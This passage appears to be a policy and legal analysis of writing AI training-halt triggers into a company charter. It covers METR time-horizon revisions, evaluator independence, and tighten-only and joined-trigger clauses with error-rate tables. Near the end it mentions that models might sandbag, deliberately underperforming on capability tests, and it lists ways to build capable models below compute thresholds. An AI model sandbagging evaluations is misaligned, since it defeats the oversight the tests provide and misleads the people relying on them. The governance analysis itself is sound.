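Evaluators revise their measures for good reasons, but a revision can put an existing model over a threshold. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. In January 2026 METR introduced a larger task set with more long tasks and re-estimated the horizons of earlier models. GPT-5's rose from about 2.3 hours to 3.6, and Claude Opus 4.5's from about 4.8 hours to 5.3. If a charter had required a halt at a three-hour horizon "as measured by METR", GPT-5 would not have triggered it in December but would have in February, even though the model had not changed.

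A dated reference to the older task set would have avoided that surprise, but that set had few long tasks and so measured the strongest models poorly. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic had the same trouble in August. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to register improvement.

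Saturation affects some triggers much more than others. If the charter requires a halt at a score of 80% on a fixed test, the trigger has already fired by the time later models all score 99%, so saturation doesn't matter. If it requires a halt when the rate of improvement doubles, saturated tests make progress look slower than it is, and the company fails to halt when it should.

Composite indexes reduce the problem by adding harder benchmarks, but their scores depend on which models and tests are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's speedup on AECI was about 1.7 in an earlier system card and about 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. The data on public models alone could be read as a single jump with the release of Mythos and no lasting change in pace. A stockholder using public data could therefore conclude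 in good faith that no halt was due, while the company's own data suggested that one was.

Anthropic calculates AECI itself, while Epoch AI publishes the original Epoch Capabilities Index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an earlier Mythos model, warns that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its scores above Epoch's. A charter that set a limit at "a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index" would need to specify whose calculation counts and what happens if the publisher rescales the index.

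Developers have also stopped naming tests in advance. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified some of its evaluations, including tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The company later disclosed that it had replaced some of those tasks before updating the policy, although one could read the policy as requiring the update first. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed tests and instead required the company to make a case that a model was well short of each threshold, because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A charter is much harder to change than a board resolution, which is a strong reason for it to fix the description of the dangerous ability and leave the tests out.

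### What developers and evaluators stand to gain

A developer that rewrites its own trigger has an obvious conflict of interest. Since February 2026, each revision of Anthropic's AI research threshold has made it harder to meet, and Anthropic was the company closest to meeting it. Its responsible scaling officer, who makes judgment calls on what the policy means, is also a co-founder. None of this shows bad faith. The threshold had been ambiguous between progress and productivity, and the company published its reasons along with the new wording. But a stockholder would find it very hard to distinguish an honest clarification from a convenient one.

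The November determination is the best evidence on the other side. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold while it was trying to sell shares, even though it could have pointed to the system card, or to researchers at both organizations who in July leaned toward the view that the threshold had not been crossed. However, meeting the threshold placed a fairly small burden on the company, because the response under the current policy is security research, closer monitoring and outside review of its risk reports. Staying silent was also risky, because a company can be sued if its prospectus leaves out something important. A company might be less candid about a threshold that stops its training.

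Anthropic's policy includes rules meant to keep its outside reviewers independent. They may not hold a financial interest in the company, their income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with AI developers, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR's published review of the February 2026 risk report found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on that evidence alone.

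But METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. So far the worst result for the company has been an embarrassing report. Under the determination clause, an unfavorable finding would stop its main business, and the simplest way to avoid one would be to restrict what the Evaluator can see. If the Evaluator couldn't examine a model, it couldn't make a determination, and training would continue. Knowing this, the Evaluator might soften its wording to keep the access it needs to warn the public.

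Developers and evaluators also exchange drafts. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report in 2025, the report and the review both went through several revisions as the two organizations exchanged comments. For the February 2026 report, METR published an original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. These exchanges probably made the work more accurate. But if a finding could trigger a halt, the company would have a strong reason to keep supplying new material until the finding changed. The charter would therefore need to specify which document counts and set a deadline for the Evaluator to issue it.

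An evaluator can also be biased toward a halt. People often join evaluation organizations because they think advanced AI is dangerous, and Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation of the current trend implies superintelligence within a year. She did not work on METR's assessment, but a company could fairly object to a clause that gave someone with those views the power to stop its training. The technical choices leave plenty of room for such bias, conscious or not. With the same data and equally defensible assumptions, an evaluator could report that Anthropic's rate of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

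## Clauses that combine a fixed definition with later updates

A charter can fix part of a definition and let the rest change. Most published ideas for doing this come from proposals for AI laws. Heim and Koessler describe two ways to keep a compute threshold current. A regulator can revise a fixed number, or the number can follow a rule, such as staying at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They would let regulators correct the threshold even when it follows a rule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds periodic reviews. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would update the methods for counting operations along with the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes compute thresholds for pausing AI development, would use capability tests to recalibrate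 the threshold but not to trigger the pause directly.

These proposals all rely on a regulator that can act quickly, but a charter can rely only on the company's board and stockholders. The clauses below adapt the ideas to a charter. Their wording, the comparison between them and the error rates do not come from any published source.

### Six intermediate designs

In these drafts, "Annex A" is a part of the charter that copies the Framework's Critical cybersecurity threshold word for word, as it stood on December 1, 2026.

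1. Tighten-only floor: "The Corporation shall stop training any model that reaches the threshold in Annex A. A later edition of the Framework may make that threshold stricter but not looser."
2. Stockholder approval: "The threshold in Annex A applies, and a later edition of the Framework has no effect until the stockholders approve it."
3. Expiry: "The threshold in Annex A applies until December 31, 2029, and then lapses unless the stockholders readopt or replace it."
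4. Fallback: "The latest edition of the Framework applies. If its publisher withdraws it, the last edition in force continues to apply, and the Successor interprets it."
5. Charter criterion: "The Corporation shall stop training any model once the Evaluator finds it more likely than not that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human guidance."
6. Joined triggers: "The Corporation shall stop training any model that exceeds the number of operations stated in SB 53 or [and] reaches the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the Framework, each as amended from time to time."

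The tighten-only floor protects against a publisher that weakens its standard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the common threshold of 10^26 operations as "intended to rise over time" so that it covers only a few systems. Those increases would have no effect under a charter with a floor. A stricter edition would still bind the company without a vote, so a Delaware court might treat the edition as a charter provision rather than an outside fact. Annex A should survive such a ruling if the charter states that the two parts are separable.

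Stockholder approval is the safest design legally because it follows the ordinary procedure for amending a charter, but for the same reason it adds little to that procedure. A drafter could also require the board to put each new edition to a vote. That might not work, because section 242 requires the board to declare an amendment advisable, and a charter probably can't force directors to recommend a text they oppose.

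An expiry date makes people look at the definition again. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey which found that US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". But an agency's rule normally stays in force during a review, while the sample clause lapses if nobody acts, so directors who dislike the trigger can let it expire. The drafter could instead forbid new training after the expiry date until stockholders adopt a replacement. Directors would then hurry to propose one, though it might be much weaker.

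The fallback deals with the problem that many LIBOR contracts had, but if the publisher loosens the Framework in March and withdraws it in June, the last edition in force is the loosened one. Falling back to Annex A would be safer. The drafter should also ask the Successor beforehand whether it will do the work.

The charter criterion resembles a proposal from the AI Futures Project. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that third-party assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, for example less than 1% existential risk a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. They call this their best guess at the ideal regime, but warn that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the regime vulnerable to incompetence or bad faith. A criterion about one specific ability leaves less to the assessor's judgment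 but ignores every other danger.

### How the designs respond to four events

The table applies when each clause takes its threshold from the source that changes or, for joined triggers, when one of the two triggers does. The last column applies when the threshold is also a score on the Evaluator's scale and every model scores higher on the new scale.

| Design | Training becomes more efficient | Framework's owner loosens a level | Regulator repeals its definition | Evaluator rescales its measure |
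|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten-only floor | A compute limit misses more models unless someone publishes a lower one | No effect | Floor stays, updates end | Dispute over whether the new scale is stricter |
| Stockholder approval | Misses more models until a vote | No effect without a vote | No effect | Old scale applies, if someone still calculates it |
| Expiry | Misses more models until the expiry date | No effect before expiry, but the looser level is an easy replacement | Old text applies until expiry | Old scale applies until expiry |
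| Fallback | Depends on the publisher lowering the limit | Looser level applies | Last version applies | False halts, because the measure still exists and the fallback never starts |
| Charter criterion | Still catches the ability | No effect | No effect | Little effect, because the criterion is in words |
| "Or" | The capability trigger can catch what the compute limit misses | The compute limit may still catch the model | The other trigger still works | More false halts |
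| "And" | Misses any model below the compute limit | Misses more models | May never halt again | False halts only if the other trigger also fires |

Most of these designs do more to control who can change a definition than to keep it current. The tighten-only floor, for instance, helps with efficient training only if the publisher tightens its standard. Since February 2026, every revision of Anthropic's AI research threshold has made it harder to reach, so a tighten-only clause tied to it would have adopted none of these revisions and worked like a static reference.

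A charter can include a formula that updates its compute limit without relying on an outside publisher. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses a similar idea called effective compute, which adjusts a threshold to account for better training methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. For example, a law could specify "10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency". Researchers have no agreed way to calculate this, so a charter would do better with a fixed schedule, such as dividing the limit by three every year.

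That schedule lowers a limit of 10^26 operations to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the limit will then be eight times too high to catch a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today. If it improves only 1.7-fold, the limit will be about five and a half times lower than it needs to be. The pace can also change abruptly, as Cotra and Denain found when they compared OpenAI's progress in 2026 with earlier years. Even in the sixfold case, the schedule is much better than a constant limit, which would be 216 times too high.

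### Who decides that a new version is stricter

The tighten-only design is easy to apply when a new edition changes only a number, since a compute limit of 10^25 is stricter than one of 10^26. The drafter should make the comparison one threshold at a time, because an edition can tighten some thresholds and loosen others. For example, Anthropic's October 2024 policy added a threshold for AI research and weakened the one for self-replication.

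A change in the kind of test is much harder to judge. A new test is clearly stricter only if it would stop every model that the old test would stop, and some others too. Anthropic's old test was whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and the new one is whether the speed of progress has doubled. An AI system could replace junior staff while overall progress sped up by only half. Several specialized systems could also double the speed of progress even if none of them could do a junior researcher's whole job. Each test can be met without the other, so neither is stricter in every case.

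US regulators had this problem with ozone, a main ingredient of smog. Until 1997, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited ozone to 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour. It then adopted a limit of 0.08, averaged over eight hours, because new research suggested that long exposure did more harm than short exposure. The new number is a third lower, but averaging over a longer period smooths out brief peaks. According to the D.C. Circuit's *South Coast Air Quality Management District, Petitioner v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), EPA thought an eight-hour limit of 0.09 would have given roughly the same protection as the old one, so the new standard was only slightly stricter.

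Federal law allows EPA to relax an air quality standard only if polluted areas keep controls that are "not less stringent" than before. EPA thought the same should apply when it tightened one. But it converted the law's pollution classes to eight-hour terms, and because the air had improved since 1990, many areas moved to a milder class. It also decided that some old requirements, including penalties in the worst areas, did not count as controls and could be dropped. States and environmental groups thought EPA had kept too few of the old requirements, while a business group argued that EPA couldn't enforce them in areas that had moved to a milder class.

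The court struck the rule down in December 2006, partly because EPA had put areas with eight-hour ozone above 0.09 under a more flexible part of the law (ELR, *South Coast Air Quality Management Dist. v. EPA*, 2006). EPA's rough conversion had become a legal boundary. The D.C. Circuit (2007) was still rejecting challenges to its interpretation the following June, ten years after EPA adopted the new limit. An AI company could train many generations of models in that time.

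A charter could instead name someone to decide whether a new test is stricter. The board has an obvious conflict of interest, and even a public agency's judgment can be challenged in court. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, Silverman considers a suit two environmental groups brought after EPA approved a Southern California rule that it had found no less strict than the federal pollution fees it replaced. The Evaluator would be more independent than the board, but it would be choosing between tests of different dangers, which is close to writing the rule.

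When a new test measures the same thing on a different scale, the drafter can avoid most of this judgment by copying a method from energy law. The U.S. Code (2010) requires the Secretary of Energy to adjust the efficiency standard for household appliances if a new test procedure changes their measured efficiency. The Secretary runs the new test on a representative sample of products that only just meet the old standard. Their average result becomes the new standard, so the efficiency required of products stays about the same.

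METR's new task set, for example, raised GPT-5's time horizon from 2.3 hours to 3.6 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 4.8 to 5.3. If a charter had set a three-hour limit on the old scale, interpolating between the two models would put the equivalent limit at about 4.1 hours, so GPT-5 would still be below the limit and Opus 4.5 above it.

The new limit depends on which models the Evaluator samples, though. GPT-5's score rose by 57% and Opus 4.5's by only 10%. If the Evaluator raised the limit by GPT-5's percentage, it would get 4.7 hours, and if it used Opus 4.5's, it would get 3.3. GPT-5 would trigger a halt under the lower limit. A charter should therefore specify how to choose the sample and require models whose scores are close to the old limit.

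This conversion doesn't work when the new test measures something different from the old one. For example, no score on a junior researcher's tasks corresponds to a doubling of the company's progress. In that case, the best rule is probably to keep the old test and add the new one, so that either can cause a halt. Nobody then has to decide which test is stricter, and any model that the old edition would have stopped would still be stopped after an update.

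But tests accumulate under a tighten-only clause. If each of nine editions added a test that wrongly stopped 5% of harmless models, and the errors were independent, the nine tests would wrongly stop 37% of harmless models. Someone would also have to keep running the old tests after their publisher abandoned them. The clause would therefore need an occasional stockholder vote to remove tests that no longer serve a purpose.

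### What joining two triggers does to the error rates

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. A charter with two triggers can pair an easy measure, such as compute, with one closer to the danger, such as a capability test. Kaplan also favors several measures for pacing AI development, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the proposal.

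*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that lawmakers have joined criteria with both "and" and "or". SB 1047 required both the compute and cost criteria to be met, while under the EU's AI Act either compute or designation by the Commission is enough.

Suppose a compute trigger misses 40% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of harmless ones, a capability trigger misses 30% and wrongly stops 15%, and their errors are independent. If either trigger is enough for a halt, a dangerous model avoids one only when both triggers miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time. A harmless model avoids a halt only when neither trigger stops it, so the false halt rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5%.

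If a halt requires both triggers to fire, the clause misses 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5% of harmless ones. Requiring both triggers therefore misses more dangerous models than requiring either one, but wrongly stops fewer harmless models.

If 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, then at these rates the "or" clause stops, on average, about 9 dangerous models and 21 harmless ones, so roughly seven in ten halts are false. The "and" clause stops about 4 dangerous models and 1 harmless one. With these figures, "or" does the least total harm if a missed halt is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false one. Most people who want a halt trigger would put the ratio far higher, since they worry about catastrophes. But with so many false halts, stockholders might repeal the clause before it stopped a dangerous model.

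Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research fall outside a limit. Wrongly counting harmless work under their definition only uses up some of a company's compute allowance, so their preference doesn't fully carry over to a clause that stops training.

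The errors of two triggers are rarely independent. If p and q are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between misses, the share of dangerous models that both triggers miss is pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)). The same formula works for false halts. The last column below shows the largest possible overlap, a correlation of about 0.8, where the other trigger also misses every dangerous model that the better one misses.

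| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or": missed halts | 12% | 23% | 30% |
| "Or": false halts | 23.5% | 18% | 15% |
| "And": missed halts | 58% | 47% | 40% |
| "And": false halts | 1.5% | 7% | 10% |

When the overlap is largest, the "or" clause performs exactly like the capability trigger alone. A drafter should therefore look for triggers that fail for different reasons. Limits on pretraining compute and pretraining loss would be a poor pair, because neither measures what reinforcement learning adds. A compute limit and a direct test of hacking ability would be better.

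Even a well-chosen pair of triggers can start to fail together when the company wants to avoid a halt, because it will look for models that set off neither. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute at inference, when the finished model produces an answer. None of the threshold regimes it covers attaches a duty to inference. If the capability test also allows the model little inference compute, a model that relies on heavy inference will set off neither trigger.

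The effect of an outdated trigger also depends on how the clause joins the two. If a halt requires both triggers, one outdated trigger, such as SB 1047's fixed cost threshold, is enough to prevent it. If either trigger can cause a halt, an outdated one that is too easy to meet causes false halts, but one that is too hard to meet does no harm as long as the other still works.

### A composite clause and its weak point

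The clause below uses a compute figure to choose models for testing, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and a charter criterion to decide whether to halt.

> (a) The Corporation shall give the Evaluator access to any model whose training will use more than 10^25 operations, counting every operation that went into its weights. On each January 1, this figure falls to one third of its previous value. (b) The Corporation shall stop training the model if the Evaluator finds it more likely than not that the model, with the tools and computing the Corporation could give it, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human guidance. (c) The Corporation shall not train the model for more than 90 days without a new written report from the Evaluator. (d) If the Evaluator cannot or will not do this work, the First Successor takes its place, and then the Second Successor.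 (e) Every three years, the Corporation shall ask the Evaluator to recommend changes to this Article, publish the answer, and, if the board does not propose the changes to the stockholders, explain why. (f) No change to an outside law, framework or measure alters this Article. If a court finds one of these provisions invalid, the others stay in force.

Paragraphs (a) and (b) form an "and" clause, since a halt requires both a large enough model and a finding. The compute requirement causes few additional dangerous models to be missed if the compute figure is low. If 5% of dangerous models fell below it and the Evaluator missed 30%, and the errors were independent, the two tests together would miss 33.5%.

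If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the schedule in paragraph (a) will keep the figure below the compute needed to match today's 10^26 run for about three years and four months. That leaves time for the first review under paragraph (e). But the falling figure will bring in more and more ordinary models, and the Evaluator will need enough staff to test them.

Of the four events, only more efficient training affects the clause much, and the schedule deals with part of that. The clause stays the same if a publisher loosens its framework or a regulator repeals its definition. If the Evaluator rescales its measure, the criterion also stays the same, though a new set of tests could still change the Evaluator's opinion of a borderline model. If the Evaluator and both successors disappear, paragraph (c) stops the training of large models until stockholders find a replacement.

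The clause covers only the danger it names, and it applies to each model separately. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even thresholds that adjust over time have problems if they are based on individual models, and it proposes regulating the company instead. A danger such as rapid AI-driven research, which depends on the whole company's progress, would need a separate paragraph in the charter.

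The clause is weakest when the Evaluator can't reach a conclusion. A report that the evidence is inconclusive still counts as a report under paragraph (c), but it contains no finding under paragraph (b), so training continues. The company's own managers are best placed to exploit this. Refusing all access would stop training after 90 days, but they could give the Evaluator enough access to write a report and too little to reach a finding. For example, they could supply the model without its best tools or deliver important data in the last week. A stockholder would struggle to prove they did so on purpose.

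Inconclusive reports would be common even without obstruction. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Models might add to the problem by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

The drafter could close the gap by reversing the burden of proof, so that training continues only if the Evaluator finds it more likely than not that the model lacks the ability. Managers would then want the evidence to be as complete as possible. But Heim and Koessler point out that proving a model lacks an ability is difficult, so a cautious Evaluator might halt the training of many harmless models. The Evaluator, or anyone with influence over it, could also stop training by declining to reach a conclusion. For an ability that could cause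 a catastrophe, the risk of unnecessary halts is probably the better one to take, because a company that can't train has a strong reason to expose an unreasonable Evaluator and ask its stockholders for a new one.
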